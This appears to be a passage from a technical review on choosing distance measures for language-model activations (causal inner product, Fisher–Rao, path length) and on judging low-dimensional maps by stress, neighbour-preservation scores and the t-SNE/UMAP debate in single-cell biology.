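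Attention allows the most freedom. It multiplies a vector from one token, called a query, by a vector from another, called a key. Any invertible change to the queries can be offset by a corresponding change to the keys. Yao and colleagues show that rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom but still allows different pairs of coordinates to be resized separately. Distances and cosines between keys can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same. Yao and colleagues point out that KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity, could discard different keys in two versions of a model with identical outputs. They propose instead measuring how much the attention scores would change, on average, if one key replaced the other, which gives the same result in both versions.

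*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) gives a broader version of the objection, that the same behaviour is possible with activations in any linear coordinate system. This is true as a statement about functions. For the residual stream of a standard transformer, though, most such changes of coordinates require an extra matrix before every normalization step, and the result is no longer a standard transformer. The objection is strong for queries and keys but much weaker for the residual stream, which is what most maps show. Even there, a weaker worry is that straight-line distance gives every direction the same weight, including directions that later layers hardly use.

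### Measuring distance by token scores

Park and colleagues look for a distance that fits the meaning of words. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without the other. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues want the directions of such concepts to be at right angles, and they propose an inner product that should achieve this, the causal inner product:

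⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Here u and v are directions in the space of token vectors, and Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary, with every token counted equally. This amounts to whitening the token vectors. The activations undergo the opposite transformation, so the distance between two final activations x and y becomes

d = √( (x − y)ᵀ Cov(γ) (x − y) )

Moving from y to x changes the token scores, and the distance d is the standard deviation of those changes over the vocabulary. If all the scores rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and d is zero. Using the inverse in the formula, as in ordinary whitening, would be a mistake.

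Park and colleagues tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, using pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" to find each direction. Under it, most pairs of concepts were nearly at right angles, and related concepts, such as verb forms, grouped together. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product also worked fairly well, although the direction from common to rare words overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still worked, but the ordinary one failed to reflect meaning, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

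Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway, and whitening can add to the effect. This objection weakens right angles as evidence that two concepts are separable, including the evidence *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses for languages. It doesn't affect the distance formula above, because the formula's link with token scores follows from algebra. The formula is still limited, because Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing their version from a family of causal inner products, and they don't cover the middle layers.

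### Measuring distance by the change in predictions

Counting every token equally gives a change in the score of an absurd next word the same weight as a change in the score of a likely one. Output-based metrics weight each token by the probability the model gives it. They also extend to earlier layers, by tracing how a small change there affects the final activation. For a small change δ to an activation, *FishBack* (2026) gives

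change in prediction ≈ ½ δᵀ G δ, with G = Jᵀ H J

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. J is the matrix of rates at which the final activation changes with the earlier one. H is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. The length of the change δ is √(δᵀGδ), so a change in a direction that doesn't affect the prediction has length zero.

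Picozzi checked the formula by making small changes to activations in 11 models, at three depths in each. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of actual to expected change in the prediction had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

The matrix G is different at every activation, so the formula doesn't directly give a distance between two activations that are far apart. A simpler option is to compare the two predictions themselves, p and q, with the Fisher–Rao distance:

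d = 2 arccos( Σ √(p × q) )

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The distance is zero when the two predictions are identical and reaches its maximum, π, when no token has positive probability in both.

Picozzi used this distance to compare ten models from different families. For each model, he tabulated the distances between its predictions for the same set of texts. The rank correlation between two models' tables averaged 0.88, compared with 0.62 for tables of distances between middle-layer activations. The higher agreement is partly expected, since all the models learned to predict similar text. It does not show that output distances describe a middle layer better.

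An output-based distance can miss important differences between activations, because these studies measure only the prediction of the next token, and an activation can also affect later predictions through attention. A name early in a story may have little effect on the next word but still determine a pronoun two sentences later. Two names could then be almost at distance zero, although the model will treat them differently. The upper limit is also a problem for maps, because pairs of texts with unrelated continuations all have distances close to π, like the ecologists' sites with no species in common.

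It is also unclear how often the choice of distance would change a map. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) and *The Geometric Wall* (2026) both argue that two activations can be close in straight-line distance but produce very different predictions, or the reverse. This is certainly possible, but *The Geometric Wall* does not compute the output-based metric in its experiments. Anyone with access to a model's outputs can check a particular map by computing its stress against both the straight-line and the output-based distance tables.

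### Distance along a curved surface

If activations lie on a curved surface, a straight line between two of them passes through a region where no activations occur. The length of the shortest path along the surface may then better measure how different they are. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line and 3.14 apart along the circle, while for neighbouring points the two distances are almost the same.

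Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, give conditions under which path length is the right distance. They treat a concept such as the date as a set of values with its own distances, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has its own direction in the activation space, that the direction varies continuously with the value, and that the cosine between the directions of nearby values falls as the distance between those values grows. They prove from these assumptions that path lengths on the surface are proportional to path lengths in the concept. The cosine is reliable only for nearby values, because the assumption about it does not cover distant ones.

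Their tests support this in part. In GPT-2's activations for the years 1900 to 1999, the order along the curve was almost exactly chronological, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But path lengths were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart. Modell and colleagues then tried the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out, and found a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1989 and 1999 are 4.6 times as far apart as 1900 and 1910. They chose the scale after seeing the first result, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. For dates of the year in a separate OpenAI embedding model, the correlation with the number of days was 0.97, but for colours the support was weak.

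Path lengths are also hard to estimate. Modell and colleagues linked each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph and added up the link lengths along the shortest route, as Isomap does. One false link between distant parts of the surface creates a shortcut that can cause very large errors. They report that such graphs often need pruning by hand. For the embedding model, they also had to reduce the data to a few principal components first, although the components they dropped often showed clear structure.

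The choice of distance between activations affects which maps have zero stress. Suppose the activations for dates formed an exact flat circle. A drawing of that circle would have zero stress if the distances between activations were measured in a straight line, but a scale-normalized stress of 0.12 if they were measured along the circle, because the drawing shows opposite dates too close together relative to neighbouring ones. Circles in real activations, however, are not flat. Modell and colleagues found that the ring of months in Mistral 7B looks round in the first two principal components but bends considerably in the third.

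The method needs a surface, and not all model vectors lie on a smooth one. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tested the vectors that GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia assign to tokens before the first layer. For each token, it counted how many tokens lie within a given radius. On a smooth surface of dimension k, this count grows as the kth power of the radius, so a log-log plot should be a straight line with slope k. In all four models, the slope changed significantly near some tokens, which rules out a smooth surface with only gentle curvature. A looser test allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it would if the surface had a small thickness in extra dimensions. GPT-2, Llemma and Mistral failed this test too.

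A surface can fail the test because it has a sharp point, a pinch or strong curvature, and passing is not evidence that it is smooth. The results concern the whole vocabulary before the model has processed any context, so they don't contradict Modell and colleagues, who studied single concepts. But they make it risky to compute path lengths over thousands of unrelated tokens. Even for a single concept, a continuous path may not exist, as with the seven separate states for weekdays.

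*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support for path length. It fits one curve to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts such as weekdays and months, and another to the model's probabilities for the corresponding words. Distances along the two curves approximately agree, so for these concepts, path length between activations is close to the distance between predictions.

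### The case for plain distances

Training produces one particular set of weights, and the distances between the resulting model's activations are facts about that model, even if other weights could give the same outputs with different distances. Yao and colleagues accept this reply but add that anyone making a claim about more than one training run should show that the distances are stable across several. The agreement of 0.62 between middle layers in Picozzi's ten models suggests that the distances are partly stable, since separate models would probably agree less if training chose among linear coordinate systems completely arbitrarily.

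Training may also favour straight-line distance indirectly, although the training objective itself does not. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a simplified model in which contexts and tokens share a set of yes-or-no concepts. The probability of a wrong token is almost zero only when the product of two vectors is very large. Many pairs of vectors would meet this condition, but gradient descent, the usual training method, moves each vector towards the other until they point the same way, so each concept has the same direction in the activations and in the token vectors. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the two directions was at least 0.97, and directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles.

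The theorem covers only part of the training problem, and it applies to the final activations and token vectors, not the middle layers. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-2, but with lower cosines than in the simulations. The tendency isn't reliable, since ordinary angles between token vectors in Gemma-2B did not reflect meaning.

Plain distance is therefore a reasonable default for the residual stream once the very long activations have been removed from the distance table, but it is worth testing. The test takes little work at the last layer, where a researcher can multiply the final activations by the square root of Cov(γ), compute a second distance table, and calculate the existing map's stress against both tables. If the stress is much higher with the second table, the map mostly shows differences that have little effect on the model's token scores.

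## Which pairs of points count: weights, neighbourhoods and large distances

Stress combines the errors of thousands or millions of pairs into one number, and long distances contribute most of that number even when every weight is 1. This suits a reader who wants to know how far apart the main groups are, but not one who wants to find the nearest neighbours of a single word.

### Why long distances dominate

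If a map puts two dots on the same spot, the pair adds d² to raw stress, where d is the distance between the two activations. A pair ten times as far apart can add a hundred times as much. There are usually more long distances than short ones, too. When points form k groups of equal size, about one pair in k lies within a group. In artificial data with seven clusters, Takaeda found that 14% of pairs lay within clusters. With a hundred topics of equal size, the share would be about 1%.

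Take two clusters of 50 activations, with a distance of 1 between activations in the same cluster and 10 between activations in different clusters. There are 2,450 short distances and 2,500 long ones, and the long ones account for 250,000 of the 252,450 in Σ d². Now draw each cluster as a single dot and place the two dots 10 units apart. Every long distance is correct and every short one is 0 instead of 1:

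normalized stress = √(2,450 / 252,450) = 0.099

This would count as a good map under the customary grades, although almost half its distances are completely wrong. Drawing every long distance as 9 instead of 10 would add 2,500 to raw stress, slightly more than the 2,450 added by collapsing each cluster to a single point.

### Giving short distances more weight

Weights can correct this imbalance. With a weight w for each pair, the normalized form is

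weighted normalized stress = √( Σ w (d − e)² / Σ w d² )

John Sammon proposed w = 1/d in 1969. Sammon's stress is usually given without the root:

Sammon's stress = ( Σ (d − e)² / d ) / Σ d

Tomihisa Kamada and Satoru Kawai went further in 1989 with w = 1/d². They were drawing networks and imagined a spring between every two nodes, with a stiffness proportional to 1/d². Each term in the numerator is then the square of a relative error, (d − e)/d, and the denominator is the number of pairs. The result is the root-mean-square relative error, so a 10% error counts the same whether the distance is long or short.

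A third option is to give pairs beyond some distance a weight of zero. This works as a score for short distances but is risky as the only goal when drawing a map. In the example, a program that left out the 2,500 long distances could put the two clusters on top of each other without increasing the stress.

For the map with two dots, Sammon's stress is 2,450 / 27,450 = 0.089 and the relative error is √(2,450 / 4,950) = 0.70. The next table compares this map with one that spreads each cluster into a disc. The discs use the best arrangement for equidistant points, and their centres are 10 units apart. The disc values are approximate.

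| Measure | Each cluster on one dot | Each cluster opened into a disc |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized stress | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Sammon's stress (no root) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Root-mean-square relative error | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Normalized stress, short distances only | 1.00 | 0.41 |

Normalized stress is nearly the same for the two maps. Spreading out the clusters lowers the raw stress of the short distances by about 2,040 but raises that of the long ones by about 1,030, because the long distances should all be 10 and now vary between about 8.4 and 11.6. With w = 1/d², the errors in the long distances are negligible and the second map is clearly better, so whether the map with two dots counts as good depends on the weights.

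Weights based on d also treat the two directions of error differently. The relative error of a pair is at most 1 when the map puts distant points together, but it has no limit when the map puts close points far apart. Curvilinear component analysis, which de Bodt and colleagues list beside Sammon's method, instead gives more weight to pairs that are close on the map. It penalizes false neighbours but tolerates the separation of true ones, so it can cut a closed surface open and lay it flat.

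When the distances between activations are all similar, none of these weights changes the stress much. If the shortest distance is 80% of the average, w = 1/d² gives that pair only 1.6 times the weight of a pair at the average distance. The nearest neighbours are also too few to have much effect on a sum over all pairs. On a map of 5,000 nouns, the ten nearest neighbours of every noun make up at most 50,000 of the 12.5 million pairs, or 0.4%. Judging how well the map preserves neighbours therefore requires a separate measure computed only from them.

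### Counting neighbours

The simplest such measure is the shared-neighbour fraction, also called recall. For each point, take its k nearest neighbours in the original space and its k nearest on the map, count how many appear in both sets, and divide by k. The score Q is the average over all N points. A random map scores k/(N − 1), so a corrected version sets chance to 0 and a perfect map to 1:

R = ( (N − 1) Q − k ) / (N − 1 − k)

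This fraction tests whether the dots nearest to a word on the map are the words most similar to it. It does not show whether a wrong neighbour was close to the word or far from it in the activation space.

Trustworthiness and continuity take that into account. Trustworthiness penalizes false neighbours, which are among a point's k nearest on the map but not in the original space:

trustworthiness = 1 − 2 / (N k (2N − 3k − 1)) × Σ (r − k)

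The sum is over all false neighbours of all points, and r is the false neighbour's original rank, with 1 for the nearest. Continuity uses the same formula for missing neighbours, which are among the k nearest originally but not on the map, and r is then their rank on the map. For k below N/2, both measures run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). High trustworthiness is evidence that points close together on the map were also close originally, and high continuity is evidence that the map has kept a point's original neighbours near it.

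Both scores can make a map look better than it is. When k is small compared with N, a random map scores about 0.5, not 0. In Takaeda's data with seven clusters, one map had a trustworthiness of 0.945 but kept only 12% of each point's 15 nearest neighbours. Most of the false neighbours came from the point's own cluster, which lowers the score only slightly.

The two-cluster example shows the same thing. Suppose differences too small to affect stress decide the order of the distances within each cluster. With k = 10 and ties on the map broken at random, the map with two dots has an expected shared-neighbour fraction of 0.20 and a trustworthiness and continuity of 0.81. The map with discs gets the same scores if its layout does not depend on those differences. The discs show the size of each cluster, but which dots are neighbours within a disc is arbitrary.

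Takaeda has two objections to neighbour counts. First, the k nearest neighbours cover a smaller radius where points are dense than where they are sparse, so the measure tests different distances in different places. Second, the cutoff is abrupt. With k = 10, the tenth neighbour counts fully and the eleventh not at all, even if they are almost equally far away. Both choices favour t-SNE and UMAP, which are built around neighbours. The objection to the cutoff is serious for activations with nearly equal distances. The objection to the varying radius is weaker if people use the map to look up nearest neighbours, since they also take the closest few dots whatever the radius.

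Takaeda instead computes stress and rank correlation separately for a band of short distances, with the same limit for every point. On a dataset with a dense core, a uniform region and a sparse shell, the method that shrank a cluster 93-fold had the highest rank correlation over all pairs, 0.82, but its correlation in the short band was −0.03.

The same idea works for any set of pairs a reader cares about. Another of Takaeda's datasets had 1,000 points, 5% of them in a separate minority with five clusters. Pairs within that minority make up only 0.25% of all pairs, so distorting their distances would barely change an overall score. On the t-SNE map, distances within the minority had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the originals, but distances between minority and majority had a correlation of almost zero. On the PCA map, the correlations were −0.03 within the minority and 0.68 between the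 groups. A reader could trust the t-SNE map for the minority's inner structure and the PCA map for its position relative to the majority.

### Cells and paragraphs

De Bodt and colleagues' scores for maps of real data show how far the two kinds of measure can disagree. One of their distance measures, σ-distortion, divides the ratio e/d for each pair by the average ratio and takes the variance, v, of the results. The root-mean-square relative error at the best map size is exactly √(v / (1 + v)). The table gives this error for 23,800 mouse brain cells and for the 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, along with the distance correlation and the share of the ten nearest neighbours kept.

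| Method | Cells: correlation | Cells: relative error | Cells: neighbours kept | Text: correlation | Text: relative error | Text: neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.92 | 0.50 | 2% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0% |
| MDS | 0.88 | 0.34 | 4% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0% |
| t-SNE | 0.45 | 0.40 | 46% | 0.27 | 0.42 | 26% |
| UMAP | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 8% |

For the cells, PCA ranks first by correlation and last by relative error. The large distances between the major classes of cells dominate the correlation, and PCA preserves them, but it shrinks many shorter distances almost to nothing.

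For the paragraphs, the relative errors of all four maps lie between 0.40 and 0.47, close to the 0.42 of the best flat map of many equidistant points. The share of neighbours kept varies much more, from almost none to 26%. A random map of so many paragraphs would keep only about 0.002%. The t-SNE map contains a lot of information about the paragraphs, but its relative error reflects almost none of it.

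### The score that t-SNE minimizes

t-SNE programs report a score of their own, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, give the exact definition. The probability of picking j as a neighbour of i is

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum is over all points k other than i. The width σᵢ is chosen separately for each point, so that the entropy of its probabilities, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. Averaging the two directions gives one value per pair, and the map distances give another:

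Pᵢⱼ = ( p(j|i) + p(i|j) ) / 2N

Qᵢⱼ = (1 + eᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + eₖₗ²)⁻¹

KL divergence = Σ Pᵢⱼ log( Pᵢⱼ / Qᵢⱼ )

The last two sums are over all ordered pairs of different points. A pair with P close to zero adds almost nothing directly, so distant pairs matter only through the denominator of Q. The score is zero if P and Q agree everywhere. The score is useful for comparing runs of t-SNE on the same data with the same perplexity, but it changes when the map is resized and doesn't directly justify any interpretation of the map.

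Adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the probabilities p(j|i) unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels. In the two-cluster example, the squared distances are 1 and 100. Adding 9,900 makes them 9,901 and 10,000, so the distances become about 99.5 and 100. The clusters have almost disappeared, but t-SNE has the same objective and can produce the same maps.

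The silhouette score measures how much the clusters have changed. For each point, it is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the point's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is 0.9 for the original clusters and 0.005 for the altered ones. Bergam and colleagues prove that a map with two equal groups, each drawn as a single dot, can minimize the KL divergence for data with a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. They also altered a dataset of 2,638 blood cells, which made its clusters much weaker but left its t-SNE map hard to tell from the original.

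Neighbour measures cannot detect this change either, because adding a constant to the distances leaves their order unchanged. Stress does detect it, since the map with two dots has a normalized stress of 0.10 for the original clusters and 0.70 for the altered ones. A reader who wants to know how strongly the data are clustered, and not only which points belong together, therefore needs a measure that uses the distances themselves.

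When distances in the data are nearly equal, small changes to the data can also greatly change the map. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues changed the squared distances by at most about 1% and obtained strikingly different t-SNE maps. In another test, adding one point at the centre of two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the clusters on the map. They chose these changes deliberately, so the tests don't show how often such failures occur. They also prove that t-SNE cannot draw one point very far from all the others, however extreme an outlier it is.

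### The elephant in single-cell biology

Biologists have argued about these standards in more detail than language model researchers have. A single-cell experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells, and biologists commonly publish the results as a t-SNE or UMAP map coloured by cell type. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that such maps distort the data so badly that they hinder exploration.

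They tested neighbours, cell types and distances, mostly on mouse cells. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original space by the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of cells in either set that are in both. The average was consistently above 0.7, and a cell at 0.7 keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also ranked the cell types by their average distance from one another, and the correlation between the rankings on the map and in the original space was at most 0.4.

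Chari and Pachter tested distances using groups of three to eight cells that were all about equally far apart. They found more than 2.5 million such groups in one dataset of mouse embryos, some tight and some wide. On the UMAP map, the tight and wide groups were spread out in the same way. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group grew 4- to 200-fold. That ratio depends on only two pairs in each group, so unlike stress, it describes the worst distortion rather than the typical one.

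Chari and Pachter also argue that distortion is inevitable, because keeping the distances between 10,000 cells within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. That number matches a common form of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, 8 ln(N)/ε², which gives a number of dimensions that is always enough. These particular cells may need fewer, so the measured distortions are better evidence than the lemma.

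Chari and Pachter trained a neural network called Picasso to arrange cells in any chosen outline, including an elephant, while preserving some of the distances between them. They compared the elephant with t-SNE, UMAP and PCA on three datasets, measuring how well the distances between cell types and the spread within each type correlated with those in the original data. The elephant did about as well as t-SNE and UMAP on distances between types, and better on spread within types. They argue that if an elephant is as faithful as a UMAP map, the shapes on a UMAP map are arbitrary.

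Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated this comparison and got the same result. They objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve, and added four measures of neighbours and classes. The table gives the limits that held on all three datasets.

| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
|---|---|---|
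| Neighbours on the map with the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
| Ten nearest neighbours kept | above 15% | below 5% |
| Silhouette score of the cell types | higher by more than 0.3 | |
| Agreement between clusters on the map and cell types (adjusted mutual information) | higher by more than 0.25 | |

The two papers largely agree about individual neighbours. Lause and colleagues report that every method kept less than 40% of a cell's ten nearest neighbours, in line with Chari and Pachter's result for the nearest 30. They disagree about whether that is good enough. On a t-SNE map, most of the cells next to a given cell are not its true nearest neighbours, but nearly all are of the right type. The map therefore supports statements about which type occupies a region, but not about which cell is most similar to another.

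The cell types came from clustering the same data, so they might favour methods that work from neighbours. Lause and colleagues acknowledge this, and they got the same outcome when they repeated the test on simulated cells with known types. But all these tests used data that contained real classes, so they show that t-SNE and UMAP separate real groups, not that the groups on a map are always real.

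Lause and colleagues found that the silhouette score was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than in the original gene space. They take this as a sign that distances in high dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving. But Bergam and colleagues' theorem shows that t-SNE can produce strong separation from data that have hardly any, so the higher score may also mean that the map exaggerates the separation.

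The papers also differ on how well a cell's neighbours predict its type. Chari and Pachter found that predictions from flat maps were consistently worse than those from higher-dimensional versions of the data. Lause and colleagues found that predictions from t-SNE and UMAP maps were as good as those from the full gene space, or better. The two papers used mostly different datasets and a different number of neighbours, so both results may be right.

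Both sides agree that flat maps distort distances, that nobody should use them for further calculations, and that any pattern they show should be checked in the original space. Lause and colleagues still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which Chari and Pachter advise against.

### Later responses

De Bodt and colleagues support using maps for exploration in their 2025 review. The review is not neutral, since Dmitry Kobak helped lead it and Leland McInnes, who co-developed UMAP, is a co-author. They compare maps to microscopes and advise testing every hypothesis independently. They also note that clustering attracts less criticism, although it reduces each point to a group label and can distort the data even more. *Optimal transport analysis of high-dimensional flow cytometry data in immuno-oncology* uses figures that match Chari and Pachter's to argue against running clustering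 programs on flat maps, but keeps the maps for exploration.

Preserving neighbourhoods also has limits. In *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations*, Snoeck, Bergam and Verma represent the data as a network that links neighbours, and look for a map that places linked points closer than some distance r and all others at least α × r apart. They prove that for almost all networks, the number of dimensions needed grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of points, even if α is well below 1, which lets the two ranges of distance overlap. The number typically also grows for networks with clear clusters.

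This result undermines the idea that a map can preserve all neighbourhoods if its large distances are allowed to be wrong. It is less severe in practice, because "almost all networks" means networks with random links, while real data have structure. The logarithm also grows slowly, so for α = 1 the general bound rules out a two-dimensional map only above about a million points, although much stronger bounds apply when a map must separate neighbours from non-neighbours exactly.

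### What carries over to activations

The defence of t-SNE and UMAP is weaker for text than for cells. In de Bodt and colleagues' results, both methods kept a much smaller share of neighbours for the paragraphs than for the mouse brain cells. Part of the drop may come from the number of points, since keeping the exact ten nearest neighbours is harder among half a million paragraphs than among 24,000 cells. Whatever the cause, someone who clicks on a dot in the text map and reads its neighbours will, on average, find fewer of the true ones.

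The argument that original distances are too noisy to preserve is also weaker for activations than for single-cell data. Single-cell experiments detect only some of the molecules in a cell, so part of the distance between two cells is measurement error. A language model given the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. The distance between two activations therefore contains almost no measurement error, though much of it may be irrelevant to a researcher's question.

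The class-based measures transfer easily to activations if the researcher has labels, such as the language of a sentence or the part of speech of a word. If 95% of the dots around a French sentence are also French, a reader can trust the map to show where the French sentences are. But the reader needs a measure of the distances between groups to conclude that French lies closer to Spanish than to German, and the t-SNE and UMAP maps of cells did poorly on that measure.

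### Choosing measures that differ

Reporting several measures helps only if they test different things. Trustworthiness, continuity and the shared-neighbour fraction all test how well a map preserves neighbourhoods, so scoring maps by these three will probably favour t-SNE. Bae, Jeon and Seo (2025), in *Metric Design != Metric Behavior*, propose choosing measures by how they behave rather than by what their designers intended.

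Bae and colleagues took 96 datasets and made 300 maps of each, picking at random from 40 methods and varying the settings. They ranked each dataset's maps by every measure and used the rank correlation between two measures, averaged over the datasets, to judge how similar the measures were. They then grouped similar measures and picked the most typical one from each group. The five they recommend are stress, KL divergence, trustworthiness and continuity (counted as one), neighbour dissimilarity, and label trustworthiness, which compares how well labelled classes separate on the map and in the original space. Their KL divergence uses a fixed setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, so it may differ from the score that t-SNE minimizes.

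The groups did not match the usual division into measures of neighbours, clusters and overall layout. The largest group contained mostly neighbour measures, but also some from the other two categories. A researcher who picks one measure from each category could therefore end up with three that test nearly the same thing.

To test the method, Bae and colleagues drew 200 sets of measures and checked how consistently the sets ranked the same maps. Sets of five to ten measures, one from each group, were more consistent than random sets or sets balanced by category, but sets of four were not. However, even sets that rank maps consistently can agree on a ranking that is wrong for the reader's purpose. Bae and colleagues also discarded as noise any measure that resembled no others, although such a measure may be the only one that tests some property.

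Their list is a sensible starting point for comparing mapping methods, but a single map of activations needs a narrower choice. If a paper claims that one prompt is an outlier, the relevant score is the stress of the pairs that include that prompt. On a map of 1,000 prompts, those are only 0.2% of all pairs.

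## What a low or high stress value allows one to conclude

Researchers who report a low stress usually want to draw a conclusion about the model, and the map is only a means to it. The argument runs:

1. The map has low stress.
2. So the distances that a viewer reads from the map are about right.
3. The original distances reflect what the model treats as similar.
4. So the pattern on the map is a fact about the model.

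Statement 3 depends on the choice of distance, and plain distance is only a reasonable default. Even if statement 3 is true, statement 2 doesn't follow from statement 1, because stress is an average over all pairs, while a viewer looks at particular dots and shapes. A pattern can also be accurate without having the cause that a viewer imagines.

### A misplaced dot on a good map

Suppose 999 activations lie evenly over a flat disc of radius 1, and one more lies 2 units above the centre of the disc. PCA keeps the plane of the disc and drops the height. The resulting map explains 99% of the variance and has a stress of 0.065, but it shows the outlier at the centre, where a viewer would take it for the most typical activation.

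Calculating stress separately for each point reveals the problem. The stress of point i uses only the pairs that include i:

point stress = √( Σⱼ (dᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ)² / Σⱼ dᵢⱼ² )

Here j runs over all the other points. The activation above the disc has a point stress of 0.69, and the others lie between 0.03 and 0.09. An MDS program would move that activation's dot outside the disc, because placing it 2 units from the centre lowers its point stress to about 0.23. The side it ends up on is arbitrary.

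The square of a map's normalized stress is a weighted average of the squared point stresses, with more weight on points far from the rest. If the weights are about equal, at most 4% of the dots on a map with a stress of 0.1 can have a point stress above 0.5, since 0.04 × 0.5² equals 0.1². On a map of 5,000 nouns, that is still up to 200 words. Low stress therefore limits how many dots can be badly wrong, but the researcher has to colour each dot by its point stress to see which ones they are. For a t-SNE or UMAP map, the researcher should first rescale the map to the size that minimizes its stress.

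Like stress itself, point stress depends mostly on long distances, and it can't show that a map has stretched a region in one direction and squeezed it in another. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* (Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă, 2026) describes a software package, distortions, that shows such stretching and squeezing in small regions by drawing an ellipse at each dot. The ellipse is roughly the shape that a small circle around the original point takes on the map. Cartographers use the same device to show how a flat map distorts the globe. A large ellipse means the map has enlarged distances in that area, and a long thin one means it has stretched them mainly in one direction.

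One test of the package used two artificial clusters of 500 points, one ten times as wide as the other. UMAP drew the clusters at similar sizes. The ellipses were smaller in the wide cluster, correctly indicating that the same distance on the map stands for a larger original distance there. When the user points at a cluster, the package redraws that area to reduce the local distortion, so the wide cluster spreads out and the narrow one shrinks. This only partly restored the true difference in width. On a map of 2,683 blood cells, the ellipses suggested that UMAP had merged two groups of monocytes, a type of white blood cell, by compressing distances in one group and enlarging them in the other.

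The ellipses are estimates that depend on the neighbourhood size the program uses. The method also assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface, which is doubtful for a language model's token vectors. Because the ellipses describe only the immediate surroundings of each dot, they would not show that the map places two distant clusters too close together. Point stress is better suited to detecting that kind of error.

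### Different pictures with similar scores

A map of 1,000 dots has 2,000 coordinates, and a stress value places only one condition on them. Many different maps therefore share any value above the minimum. How much their distances can differ depends on how low the stress is. If two maps of the same activations have normalized stress s and s′, then

root-mean-square difference between their distances ≤ (s + s′) × root-mean-square original distance

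Two maps of the same activations can differ by at most the sum of their stress values. If we treat each list of distances as a vector, the direct path from one map's vector to the other's can't be longer than the path through the original's. Two maps that each have a stress of 0.05 can therefore differ by at most 10% on this measure, while two maps that each have a stress of 0.4 can differ by up to 80%.

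Machado and colleagues tried to make misleading maps that score well. They started from t-SNE, UMAP, MDS and Isomap maps of six datasets. For each map, they trained one neural network to predict how well each point would score on a chosen measure at any position, and a second to move the points to where the predicted scores were high. The chosen measure was trustworthiness, continuity, the overlap between a point's neighbours in the original data and on the map, the share of neighbours with the same label, or all four together. They repeated this with four neighbourhood sizes, for a total of 480 experiments, and scored every altered map on 17 measures.

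The neighbourhood scores often stayed high on plainly bad maps. One altered map of a human-activity dataset had most of its dots collapsed towards a corner, but its trustworthiness was only 0.02 lower than the original t-SNE map's. A viewer would probably distrust such a map, so Machado and colleagues also spread the dots out with a few steps of a network-drawing program. This barely changed the scores but produced tidy shapes that were equally false, such as a dumbbell and a ring in maps of handwritten digits.

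Normalized stress usually got worse when the networks optimized a neighbourhood measure, as did the correlations between original and map distances. Scoring a map on both kinds of measure would therefore expose many of the fakes. But in the nine examples Machado and colleagues tabulate, normalized stress worsened in five and improved in four, while the ordinary correlation between distances fell in seven. Map size may explain the difference. For the two datasets of handwritten digits, normalized stress lies between 0.79 and 0.98 both before and after the changes, as it would if the maps were far too small for their layout to affect stress much.

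They recommend a set of eight measures that includes both normalized and scale-normalized stress, but then say they do not propose using stress, because it has no upper limit and changes with the size of the map. Scale-normalized stress has neither problem, so neither is a reason to leave it out.

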